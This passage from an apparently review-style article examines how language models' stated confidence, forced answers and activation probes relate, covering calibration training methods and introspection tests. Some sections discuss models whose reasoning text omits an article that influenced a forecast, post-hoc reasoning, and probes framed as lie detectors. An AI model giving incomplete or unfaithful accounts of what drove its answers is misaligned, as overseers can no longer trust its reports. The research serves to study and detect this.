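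Both studies identify commitment by looking back from the final answer, so they never count a preference that the model later abandons. A rule applied during the reasoning can't exclude such cases. *VERS* (2026) treated an answer as settled once four forced answers in a row agreed, typically after 540 tokens. Returning that answer gave 39.5% accuracy on 387 questions, 13.7 points less than letting the model continue. When the model stopped reasoning at that point and wrote its answer normally, accuracy was 49.4%, 3.9 points below the full result. Much of the loss therefore came from forcing the answer rather than from skipping the remaining reasoning.

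Forced answering changes what it measures. The prompt pushes the model to choose when it might have kept deliberating, and the model may work out its answer only then, from the words already in the text. Wang and Wei (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, gave models finished reasoning texts with the sentences in random order. In one configuration, accuracy was 83.5% with the shuffled sentences, 84.2% with the original order and 49.9% with no reasoning text. A model can evidently extract an answer from a reasoning text without following its argument, so a correct forced answer doesn't prove that the model had reached that answer before the prompt.

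Results also vary with the task. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that when models were forced to answer partway through their reasoning, their answers often stabilised early and rarely switched. But in *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), models forced to answer after their first reasoning step were right on fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually solved.

### A reply about the next word

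A November 2026 reply raises a different doubt about the probes. Just before a model writes "York", its activations must contain the information needed to produce that word. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the candidate the model is about to mention, even if the model has not settled on an answer.

Han, Kim and Jeon's *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) separates a model's final answer from the candidate it is about to mention by using reasoning texts that mention a wrong candidate before the right one. At the token just before the wrong candidate, they trained one probe to predict the next candidate and another to predict the final answer. On synthetic puzzles with Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe reached 96.6% accuracy, compared with 23.4% for guessing among the wrong candidates. The second reached only 22.1%, compared with 18.6% for guessing. Llama 3.1 8B gave similar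 results.

In a more exploratory test, they replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. The model then named the second candidate 70% of the time, but its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without the swap. The candidate a model is about to mention can therefore differ from the one it will choose.

Han and colleagues also report a counterexample to their own reply. They gave Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions from MMLU and used an attention probe over the whole reasoning text, as *Reasoning Theater* did. The probe for the final answer now beat the majority-letter baseline by 63 percentage points, while the probe for the next option beat its baseline by 23 points. The final-answer probe could decode the answer before the model had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, this probe predicted the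 model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 12%, so it was decoding the model's choice rather than the correct answer.

They also couldn't decode the answer early in a distilled 7B version of R1. A quarter of the way through its reasoning, their probe was right 29.4% of the time, barely above the 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. But that probe pooled only 64 tokens, and *Reasoning Theater* had already found that answers emerge later in smaller models. The reply shows that a good probe score can come from the next word, but it doesn't explain the early MMLU results, where the answer was decodable before the reasoning began.

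Steering gives some evidence that early information influences the outcome. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) decoded a model's decision to call an external tool from activations at the end of the prompt. Steering the activations along the decoded direction reversed 7% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model and test, and the reasoning text often justified the new decision. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) also changed answers by steering along a direction found in activations from before the reasoning, but doesn't claim that the direction represents an existing commitment. Steering can change the final answer even if the model had not yet settled on one.

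### Forecasts with all three readings

In July 2026, Sarfati and colleagues, at Goodfire and the forecasting company Eternis, compared all three readings on the same forecasts. Their main model is Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that Eternis trained to predict real events. One question is which court will hold the first hearing for a rapper facing a terrorism charge. The prompt usually includes several news articles, and the model writes its reasoning, an answer and the probability that the answer is right. The researchers trained the probe on whether past forecasts had come true, so it estimates the same probability.

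On 3,020 forecasts, the probe had an expected calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the stated probability. The two ranked forecasts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. Forecasts with a stated probability of 0.93 came true 70% of the time, and those at 0.75 came true only 44% of the time. Recalibration could reduce this error. In two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, the probe also ranked forecasts better than the stated probability did. But after the researchers excluded responses whose reasoning contained a draft answer or probability, the probe's ranking advantage was clear only for GLM-4.5-Air.

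To find out which evidence mattered, the researchers removed one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons. They averaged the stated probability over three responses with and without the article. They also checked whether the wording of the reasoning changed more than it normally varies between responses to the same prompt.

The stated probability moved by more than 0.05 in 460 comparisons. In 107 of these, or 23%, the reasoning text showed no change beyond normal variation, but the probe moved by 0.065 on average, and in the same direction as the stated probability 78.5% of the time. In the comparisons of stated probabilities with correctness probes, by contrast, disagreements usually arose because the stated probability did not follow the probe.

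Across all the tests, including some with a fabricated article, the size of the probe's movement had a rank correlation of 0.565 with the size of the change in stated probability. The correlation with changes in the reasoning text was 0.215, but that figure covers only the removals and depends on a crude measure of similarity based on shared words and character sequences. The similarity score hardly changes if the model replaces "likely" with "unlikely" in one sentence, even though the meaning changes greatly.

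Chance may also account for some of the 107 cases. Suppose that stated probabilities for a single prompt vary with a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two averages of three then has a standard deviation of

$$0.05 \times \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 0.041$$

With normally distributed variation, the difference between stated probabilities would exceed 0.05 in about 22% of comparisons, or nearly 290 of the 1,303, even if no article had any effect. In that case, there would be no influence for the reasoning text to reveal. The probe's agreement with the stated probabilities doesn't show that an article had an effect, because if the probe reads activations from the same responses, a random difference between those responses could move both measures.

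The test with a fabricated article checks disclosure more directly. The researchers added one misleading article to each of 489 prompts and had another model judge whether the reasoning mentioned it. The forecaster accepted and mentioned the article in 81.2% of cases, and mentioned but resisted it in 14.7%. It accepted the article without mentioning it in only 12 cases (2.5%). This is much lower than 23%, but the two figures measure different things. The reasoning can keep a similar length and wording after an article is removed even if the original text cited the article openly, so similar wording doesn't necessarily indicate an omission.

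### What reasoning adds to a forecast

If a forecast depends little on the reasoning text, it is less surprising that the two sometimes change independently. To test how much it does, the researchers gave a 32B version of the forecaster an empty reasoning block, so that it had to answer at once. On the main test set, its average stated confidence for each question had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its average after full reasoning, and was not systematically higher or lower. On two other question sets, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.78.

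The forced answer matched the model's most common answer after reasoning on 67% of the main questions, and on 64% and 56% of the questions in the other two sets. Some of the mismatch is probably ordinary variation, since the 8B forecaster often gave different answers to the same question even with full reasoning. Still, average stated confidence barely changed even though a third of the answers did, which suggests that stated confidence mostly reflects how predictable the question is rather than the merits of a particular answer.

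Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. It usually concentrated probability on the answer that already had the most. When the forced answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it 4% of the time and left the same wrong answer in place 72% of the time. The researchers conclude that forecasts are largely fixed before reasoning begins. That may be specific to forecasting, where the deciding facts are often missing from the prompt and reasoning cannot supply them. When the forced answers were spread over many candidates, the model was right only 13% of the time even after reasoning.

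A model's stated confidence can also fail to reflect the doubts in its reasoning text. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, and measured their confidence just before and just after each hesitation in their reasoning. Their confidence did not consistently fall. One model rated its confidence in a wrong answer at 9 out of 10 after correcting itself repeatedly in its reasoning text.

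### The term "lie detector"

Sarfati and colleagues call their probes lie detectors because the probes respond when an article influences the forecast but the reasoning doesn't show it. The term usually has a narrower meaning. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, defines a lie detector as a method that classifies whether a statement is a lie for a given model. The forecasting probe estimates whether a forecast is correct, which is a different task because a forecaster can be wrong without lying.

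A model that leaves out an article that influenced its forecast has given an incomplete account, which is different from lying. It would come closer to lying if it wrote that the article had made no difference while internally representing that it had. The study looked for missing mentions and unchanged wording, not for false denials. A model may also have no access to what influenced its forecast, in which case even an honest model could not report it.

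The probe also doesn't reveal an article's influence from a single response. The researchers detected the influence by comparing forecasts made with and without the article, and anyone who can make that comparison can see the stated probability change without a probe. The probe also reacted less when the text hid the influence, whereas a detector of concealment should react more. When the researchers matched cases by how far the stated probability had moved, the probe shifted by 0.065 where the text hadn't changed and by 0.088 where it had.

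The evidence for better calibration doesn't support the label either. It came from another probe, which used a different layer and pooling method. And Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found that probes of earlier language models often outperformed the models' outputs simply because the probes were better calibrated on uncertain answers. The forecaster's results are consistent with this, since its stated probabilities ranked its forecasts as well as the probe did.

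## Training models to state better-founded confidence

If a model's activations contain a good estimate of its chances of being right but the model states that estimate badly, a little training should make its stated confidence more accurate. Training can therefore help explain why the readings differ. But accurate reports after training don't prove that the estimate was there before, because training may also teach a model something new, such as which topics it tends to get wrong.

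### A reward for accurate confidence

Reasoning models usually learn through reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual score, $c$, is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so overconfidence costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty from this score. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it, and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is

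$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$E[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero only when $q = p$, so the expected reward is highest when the model states the true probability. That maximum is $p^2$, so the best answer to choose is the one most likely to be right. If Glasgow has a 0.6 probability of being right and York 0.3, the highest expected reward is 0.36 for Glasgow and 0.09 for York. Stating 0.85 for York would lower its expected reward to −0.21.

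The correctness term is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving answers it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. The type of penalty matters too. *Rewarding Doubt* bases its reward on a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit. If that penalty replaced the Brier penalty here, an answer with an even chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, less than the 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong.

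HotpotQA is a test whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. Damani and colleagues removed some of the necessary paragraphs, then trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 of the questions. Accuracy on the original test was 62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% with a correctness reward alone. The table compares the confidence measures, and its last two columns give averages over six other datasets.

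| Confidence measure | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, correctness reward only | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Token probability, same model | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe, same model | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Stated, RLCR | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the token probability of the model without confidence training ranked answers slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did. That fits the idea that the information was already available and training mainly put it into the stated number. But on the other datasets, the trained number ranked answers better than the token probability or the probe did. The probe is a weak comparison because it read only the final layer, but training may also have produced new information.

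The written analysis may account for some of RLCR's better calibration. Without it, RLCR's ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. Asking the model trained only for correctness to write the same kind of analysis lowered its ECE just from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from RLCR's reward.

### Separate rewards and separate targets

RLCR applies one reward to the whole response, so the confidence penalty also affects how the model reasons. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that improving an overconfident model's accuracy conflicts with improving its calibration. The model tends to be more confident when it is right, so training it to give right answers more often raises its average confidence, but calibration requires lowering it.

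But their proof treats accuracy as fixed when it works out how to improve calibration. Suppose the model's average confidence on a question is $\bar{q}$, its accuracy is $\mu$, and the penalty is $(\bar{q} - \mu)^2$. If both can change, the inner product of the two directions of improvement, in the same metric that Ma and colleagues use, is

$$2(\bar{q} - \mu)\bigl(\text{Var}(c) - \text{Cov}(c, q)\bigr)$$

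A negative value would mean a conflict. Since $q$ lies between 0 and 1, the covariance can't exceed the variance, so the value is never negative for an overconfident model. Higher accuracy closes the gap between confidence and accuracy. A conflict is therefore avoidable, though training on small, noisy samples could still produce one.

The method of Ma and colleagues, DCPO, applies the correctness reward only to the tokens of the reasoning and answer, and a confidence reward only to the tokens of the stated number. The confidence reward is $-|q - t|$, where the target $t$ mixes the correctness of this response with the share $s$ of right answers among eight attempts at the question:

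$$t = \lambda s + (1 - \lambda)c$$

This reward isn't always highest when the model states the true probability. If the weights are equal and the model gets a question right 70% of the time, the target is 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. A model that can't tell whether its answer is right earns the highest expected reward by stating 0.85, the more likely target. With a squared penalty, it would do best by stating 0.70. Ma and colleagues prove that the trained confidence converges to the model's accuracy, but their proof assumes a proper score, and absolute distance isn't one.

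DCPO nevertheless worked well on Qwen3-8B. Over five sets of mathematics problems, its average accuracy was 60.8% and its ECE 0.128, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. The model trained only for correctness scored 60.4%, but 57.4% when it also had to state a confidence, so most of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy may come from this requirement. Separating the rewards did clearly help DCPO, though. Without the separation, its accuracy fell to 57.3% and its ECE rose to 0.258.

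Finlay and colleagues separate the targets instead. Their method, CALIBER, has the model state one confidence before reasoning and another after answering. Apart from a reward for correct formatting, each response earns

$$R = c + \bigl[1 - (q_{\text{before}} - s)^2\bigr] + \bigl[1 - (q_{\text{after}} - c)^2\bigr]$$

Finlay and colleagues trained 7B and 30B models from the company Cohere to give two confidence numbers on mathematics problems. They trained the first number using the model's success rate over several attempts, and the second using the correctness of the finished answer. On new problems of the same kind, the 7B model's second number had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best method with a single number. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers also used these problems to choose which training checkpoint to report.

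Training can lower ECE without making confidence informative. One method they compared trained the 30B model to state a single confidence before reasoning, and reached an ECE of 0.023 but an AUROC of 0.508.

Swapping CALIBER's two targets raised ECE on all three sets of unfamiliar questions in both models. For the 30B model on TriviaQA, ECE rose from 0.111 to 0.256, while AUROC fell only from 0.857 to 0.840. The choice of target therefore affected the level of confidence more than how well it ranked right answers above wrong ones. Seeing the finished answer changed the 7B model's confidence only slightly on unfamiliar questions, raising it by an average of 5.0 percentage points when the answer was right and lowering it by 3.6 when it was wrong.

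### A final number and a marker in the reasoning

In April 2026, *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* compared two kinds of training on factual questions. One trained the model to state a final confidence $q$, with a reward of $2q - q^2$ for a right answer and $-q^2$ for a wrong one, which is RLCR's reward multiplied out. ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly to 35.8%. Stating 35.8% every time would have given a Brier score of 0.230, so the trained confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

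Training changed the model's next-token probabilities almost only where it wrote the confidence digit. The researchers also compared the model's activations before and after training using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which equals 1 when two sets of activations have the same geometry. CKA stayed close to 1 at every layer. They conclude that training sharpened a confidence-related structure that was already present.

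These results make it unlikely that training reorganised the activations as a whole, but it could still have added a smaller signal. CKA depends mostly on the directions in which activations vary most, so it could miss a new signal along a direction in which they vary little. The change in the digit shows where training affected the output but does not identify the source of the information.

The other kind of training taught the model to write an "uncertain" marker at doubtful points in its reasoning. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without it and 0 with it. If the marker doesn't affect the answer, a model with a chance $p$ of being right should write it when

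$$3.5p > 5p - 2(1-p), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < \tfrac{4}{7} \approx 0.57$$

The marker is therefore a yes-or-no confidence report inside the reasoning text, with a meaning that the reward defines. "Wait" has no such definition.

After training, 59% of wrong answers came with a marker, up from 38%. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%, but the share of responses with a proper answer line also rose, from 59% to almost 100%, which could explain much of the gain. At the marker, centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of similarity between representations, fell progressively in the later layers. The researchers infer that producing the marker required a new internal state. If so, a marker that predicts errors after training is poor evidence that the model had an internal signal of those errors before training.

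### Learning from sampled answers and from a probe

This kind of training doesn't require reinforcement learning. *ConfTuner* (2025) applies a Brier penalty directly to the probabilities of the confidence tokens. Another option is to train the model on examples of the confidence it should state.

Cacioli tried this with Gemma 3 4B, whose stated confidence was almost always near the maximum. The model answered 2,000 trivia questions ten times each, and the number of right answers to each question set its target confidence, from 5% to 95%. Cacioli trained the model on these targets with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights unchanged. The preregistered plan was to keep only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on wrong answers.

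The training lowered AUROC from 0.554 to 0.509. The filter had removed most of the low targets, so the model could do well on the training examples by stating about 95% every time. When Cacioli put the 893 excluded questions back, AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled targets reached only 0.501, so practice with the format doesn't explain the improvement.

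This second analysis was exploratory, and its success was limited. The model stated either 5% or 95% in nearly every case, and was right 22.3% of the time when it stated 5% and 77.1% of the time when it stated 95%. Its accuracy also fell from 57.2% to 49.7%, so training had changed its answers as well as its stated confidence. A probe on the untrained model had an AUROC of 0.837, so the information was already decodable when the initial attempt at training failed. Such a failure is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the information.

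A follow-up, *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, trained a linear probe to predict correctness from a model's activations, then used LoRA to train the model to state the probe's score as its confidence. In seven of eight models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the probes had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.88, while average stated confidence was about 95% to 99%. After training, the stated confidence of models with up to 32 billion parameters recovered 91% to 115% of the probe's discrimination. At 70 billion parameters, a two-stage version closed 66% of the gap, but only when the researcher read the probabilities of the confidence tokens instead of the written number.

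According to the study, untrained models have a routing problem, in which information about correctness exists but doesn't reach the stated number. The recovery is good evidence that models can learn to express what a probe detects. But a recovery above 100% means that some models ranked answers better than the probe that supplied their targets, so training must have done more in those models than connect the probe's estimate to the output. LoRA changes the computation at many points, so a model can learn to combine information in ways that a linear probe can't.

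### Transfer to new domains

The improvement should carry over to unfamiliar subjects if training only connects a general estimate of success to the stated number, but it should mostly stay within the topics used in training if the model learns its typical success rate on each one.

CALIBER's results seem to favour a general estimate. Its 30B model trained only on mathematics, yet the AUROC of its stated confidence on TriviaQA rose from 0.597 to 0.857. Because this comparison is within a single dataset, the model gained nothing from recognising which dataset a question came from. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) also removes that advantage from its scores, and its LoRA-trained confidence measure had an average AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.698 for agreement among five samples. *Rewarding Doubt* also found transfer to new tasks, which its abstract describes as a sign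 of "general confidence awareness".

But the signal that transfers need not be an estimate of correctness. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering, the probability they would give to the correct option. A linear probe at the end of the network made the prediction, and LoRA trained the network together with the probe. The researchers compared these predictions with accuracy and with output consistency, which they define as

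$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the $M$ options. Consistency is 1 when one option has all the probability, whether or not it is the right one.

On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions from specialties absent from the training set, the predictions correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The predictions were far too high on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option. Models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency more closely than accuracy when tested on medicine and general science.

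Yax and colleagues call the general signal first-person because the model draws on how concentrated its own answers are. They call the local signal third-person because the model learns its record on particular topics much as an outside observer could. After such training, a model that always answers York to a question unlike its training questions would probably still report high confidence in that answer.

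The experiment covered only multiple-choice questions that the models answered without reasoning, so it doesn't show what transfers when a model can check a finished solution. But its results could explain CALIBER's transfer without assuming that the model has general knowledge of correctness, since consistent answers to trivia questions are also more often right.

### Causal tests

Transfer alone can't show that a model trained to report its confidence uses an internal estimate that existed before that training. A stronger test would find such an estimate in the model before the training, change it afterward, and check whether the stated confidence changes too while the question stays the same.

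*Making LLMs Say What They Know* reports that swapping activations at the confidence token changed the model's stated confidence in about 90% of cases in either direction, while swapping them in the middle of the question had no effect. However, the model computes its stated number from the activations at the confidence token, so swapping them should change that number wherever it originally came from.

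*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* trained Llama 3.1 8B only to choose between answering a question and delegating it, yet the model's stated confidence also came to match its uncertainty about the answer options more closely. The model's internal directions for stated confidence and answer certainty aligned, and intervening on the relevant directions changed its stated confidence while largely preserving accuracy. This is good evidence that training strengthened the link between stated confidence and an existing signal, the model's uncertainty among the answer options. However, that uncertainty can be low when the model is wrong.

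### When one reading learns from another

Agreement between two readings is good evidence only if they don't share the same errors. Suppose an answer starts with even odds of being right, and two readings with independent errors each favour it by three to one. Together they give odds of nine to one, or a probability of 0.90. If the second reading has simply learned to reproduce the first, the odds stay at three to one, or 0.75:

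$$P(c = 1 \mid \text{probe}, \text{stated}) = P(c = 1 \mid \text{probe})$$

If a model learned to report its confidence from a probe, its reports are therefore not independent evidence for what the probe indicates. If the probe gives high scores to wrong answers about familiar people, the model will probably learn to state high confidence in them too. The trained reports may still contain information that the probe's score lacks, as the recoveries above 100% suggest. To measure how much, researchers would have to test whether the reports help predict which new answers are correct after controlling for the probe's score.

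The same problem affects Miao and Ungar's steering correction, which makes the stated number match a probe, and Kale's future confidence distillation, which trains an early probe on the output of a later one. A milder version arises when a probe and a model's stated confidence are trained separately on the same graded answers, because both can pick up the same accidental patterns.

Training a model's stated confidence can also change its reasoning text. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) trained models on confidence labels without instructing them to reason. The models began to write longer responses, with phrases such as "let me double-check", when their confidence was low. The hesitant wording and the low number agree partly because the same training produced both.

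Fine-tuning can also make an existing probe unreliable. *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence* (2026) changes a model's activations only in layers after the one its probe reads, because changes to earlier layers would alter the probe's input. LoRA training often changes those earlier layers, so a probe trained beforehand needs to be tested on newly graded answers. A new probe may detect a signal that the confidence training created.

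## What the disagreements show about introspection

Introspection is the capacity to discern one's own mental states, but researchers define it in several ways, and the same case can count as introspection under one definition but not another. Without specifying a definition, we can't conclude that a model is unable to introspect on its confidence because it states 85 for an answer that a probe puts at 0.665, or that it is able to because the two readings agree.

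### Definitions that come apart

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose the least demanding definition, under which a model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause the report. When Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro described how it had written a poem, it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. The model can't read aloud, and its description was most likely an imitation of how human writers talk about their work, so the report doesn't meet the definition. In another example, Gemini 1.0 Pro correctly inferred from the consistency of its recent responses that its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens, was low. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection.

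But anyone who read those responses could have made the same guess. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) compare this to taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake. The person can then say correctly whether they have a fever, but not by introspection. They therefore require introspection to involve privileged access, meaning that it must give more reliable information about the model's internal states than an outsider could get with the same amount of computation or less. They tested this on sampling temperature with four GPT and Gemini models. The models nearly always judged their temperature to be high after writing a "crazy" sentence and low after writing a factual one. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and did no better than chance at either.

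Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that even privileged access isn't enough. They also require second-order computation, in which the report comes from a representation of the model's own processing, such as "my answer was a guess". Suppose that tampering with a model's activations $h$ makes the vector unusually long, and that a simple rule in the model prints "my activations were altered" whenever

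$$\lVert h \rVert > \tau$$

for some threshold $\tau$. The sentence is accurate, the altered state causes it, and a reader of the text alone couldn't have known. Yet the rule only responds to a length, much as a thermostat responds to heat. Singh and colleagues compare the difference to one between computer programs. Every program uses values in memory, but only some can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them.

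| Case | Accurate and caused by the state | Privileged access | Second-order computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing how it wrote the poem | No | No | No |
| Judging temperature from its own text | Yes, when correct | No | Not required |
| Threshold rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| Representing its answer as a guess after reading its own hedges | Yes, when correct | No | Yes |

The last row, an invented case, shows that second-order computation doesn't guarantee privileged access, since a model could form a representation of its own uncertainty from text that anyone can read. Singh and colleagues require both second-order computation and privileged access for introspection.

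### The argument from mismatch

The argument that disagreement shows a failure of introspection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The probe reads a state that the model has.
2. If the model introspected on that state, its report would match the probe.
3. The report does not match the probe.
4. So the model does not introspect on that state.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but all three are doubtful when the state is confidence.

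A probe trained on graded answers may not measure the model's confidence, because it can predict errors from a question's topic or the names in it. If the probe responds to how obscure a question is and the model's stated confidence does not, the model has failed to use information that helps predict errors, which is different from failing to observe its own confidence.

An introspective report could also be accurate without matching the probe, because the model might be reporting another state, such as its commitment to the answer. Asking the question may also change the state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, tested this with probes for four affective states (wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity) in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. At each turn of a conversation, they asked the model to rate one of the states from 0 to 9. They read the probe over the model's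 previous response, and again at the start of its answer to the rating question. Among the model-state pairs with a significant positive association, the earlier probe reading explained 2.0% of the variance in the ratings and the later one explained 13.6%. The rating question shifted the probe's score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, and a question about the length of the previous response shifted it just as far. A rating can therefore be related to the model's state when it answers but only weakly related to its state beforehand.

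The match may be closer partly because the later probe reads activations that are already producing the rating. The objection is also weaker for confidence than for affective states. A later question can't alter the activations at earlier tokens, so a model can still retrieve an assessment it made before the question. Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that their models did this, but the swap experiments in Gemma 3 27B showed that its stated confidence draws on an assessment stored before the request.

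Whether the model's report matches a probe also depends on how the researcher asks the model for its confidence. In Ghosh and colleagues' audit, the confidence levels that models gave as numbers, labels and bets hardly agreed, so a probe could not have matched all three. Another output, such as P(True), may reflect the model's assessment well even when the stated number does not.

### A state that the researcher creates

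Researchers can avoid the doubt about what a probe reads by creating the internal state themselves. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the internal computation of eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions. The interventions included zeroing activations, scaling them and adding noise. Ferrara then asked each model whether its computation had changed and how confident it was in that answer. The study also included matched sham runs, in which nothing was altered.

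In the largest set of tests, with 11,216 matched pairs from two models, the yes-or-no answers distinguished real interventions from shams no better than chance (AUROC of about 0.5007). Linear probes on the activations, however, detected the intervention with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B and 75.0% in Mistral 7B, where chance was 50%. Probes on later layers made no errors on the test examples. Ferrara had also trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to report one kind of intervention. It answered correctly in all 100 intervention trials and all 100 sham trials, so the test could detect accurate reports when a model made them.

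This is much stronger evidence of a mismatch than a disagreement between stated confidence and a correctness probe, because Ferrara knew what had changed. The results also show that a model's confidence can carry information about a change that its answer misses. Qwen2.5-7B always answered that nothing had changed, but its average confidence in that answer was 0.858 in sham runs and 0.620 after an intervention. This confidence separated the two with an AUROC of 0.647. In GLM-4-9B, confidence predicted whether the yes-or-no answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.587. In the other six models, it did no better than chance. The Qwen and GLM results were the highest of eight estimates, and the analysis did not correct for selecting them, so Ferrara considers only the Qwen result established.

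The intervention lowered Qwen's confidence, but the lower number doesn't necessarily describe the intervention. Damaging a model's computation could make all its answers less certain, including its answer about whether anything had changed. Comparing the intervention with a sham run can't rule this out. A better comparison would be with random damage that disrupts the output equally. If Qwen's confidence fell just as much after the random damage, that would suggest general disruption. If it fell only after certain kinds of change, that would be better evidence that the model distinguished among its internal states.

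Ferrara concludes that the failure is in the path from the internal state to the verbal report. The trained model shows that such a path can exist, but training may have created it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a similar result by Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect added vectors with up to 95.5% accuracy on new concepts. The paper treats this result as evidence that models have more introspective ability than they normally display. Singh and colleagues warn that such training may instead create a task-specific mechanism.

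### The argument from match

Now suppose that stated confidence and a probe agree closely across a set of questions. One explanation is that the model observes the state that the probe reads. Another is that both readings depend on how hard the questions are. If stated confidence $s$ and the probe's score $p$ are both related to difficulty $d$ and have nothing else in common, their correlation is

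$$r_{sp} = r_{sd}\, r_{pd}$$

If the two readings had correlations of −0.7 and −0.8 with difficulty, and were related only through difficulty, they would correlate with each other at 0.56. A quiz-setter's ratings of how easy the questions are would also correlate with both readings, but that would not show that the quiz-setter had observed the model's internal state.

Difficulty can also make the readings disagree if each responds to a different sign of it. The probe might respond to how obscure the names in a question are, and the stated number to how technical the wording sounds. If these features are unrelated across the test questions, the readings will be unrelated too. The readings can therefore agree or disagree across questions without any introspection.

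Singh and colleagues developed controls for this problem, though they tested self-reports other than confidence. In one experiment, they revisited work by Ji-An and colleagues, who had shown models sentences with labels computed from the models' own activations. The models learned to predict the labels of new sentences, which suggested that they could monitor those activations. In one version, the sentences described actions and the labels came from a probe trained to detect ethical violations. Singh and colleagues retrained the probe on shuffled labels, so its output no longer matched the sentences' meaning. Llama 3.1 8B then did little better than always guessing the more common label. In another version, the labels came from the main direction in which the activations varied. A classifier given only the layer-0 vectors, which the model computes from each token separately, predicted these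 labels at least as well as the model did.

A related control used prompts that contradicted what a model had learned in training, for example by saying that the capital of France is Rome. Researchers measured how strongly each competing answer appeared in the model's activations, sorted the results into three classes, and asked the model to predict the class. For the answer learned in training, Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time and Gemma 3 27B 48%. Classifiers that saw only the layer-0 vectors for the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", were right 50% and 57% of the time. The names alone were therefore enough to match the models' apparent self-knowledge.

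These controls undermine the original evidence for privileged access, but they don't show that the models lack it. Shuffled labels can produce a direction that the model never uses, and people can't report the activity of an arbitrary group of their own neurons either. For confidence, a comparable control would be to predict the stated number from the words of the question and answer. Another would be to keep the question fixed and check whether the readings still agree across different attempts.

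### How people judge their own confidence

Research on people shows that they can make useful confidence judgements without observing their own mental states. Singh and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson (1977), who found that people often make up explanations of their own behaviour, and Koriat (1997), who studied how people judge their own memory. A person who seems to know whether they have memorised something may be relying on how familiar it feels, without any access to the memory itself. People tend to know more about familiar subjects, so confidence based on familiarity can be fairly accurate. Accuracy alone therefore can't show that a person observed their own mental state.

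Fleming and Daw (2017) modelled confidence as an inference about whether one's own choice was right. In their second-order model, this inference has the same mathematical form as judging someone else's performance. A person combines evidence about the problem with knowledge of the choice they made. The inference produces their confidence, so there is no existing confidence for them to observe.

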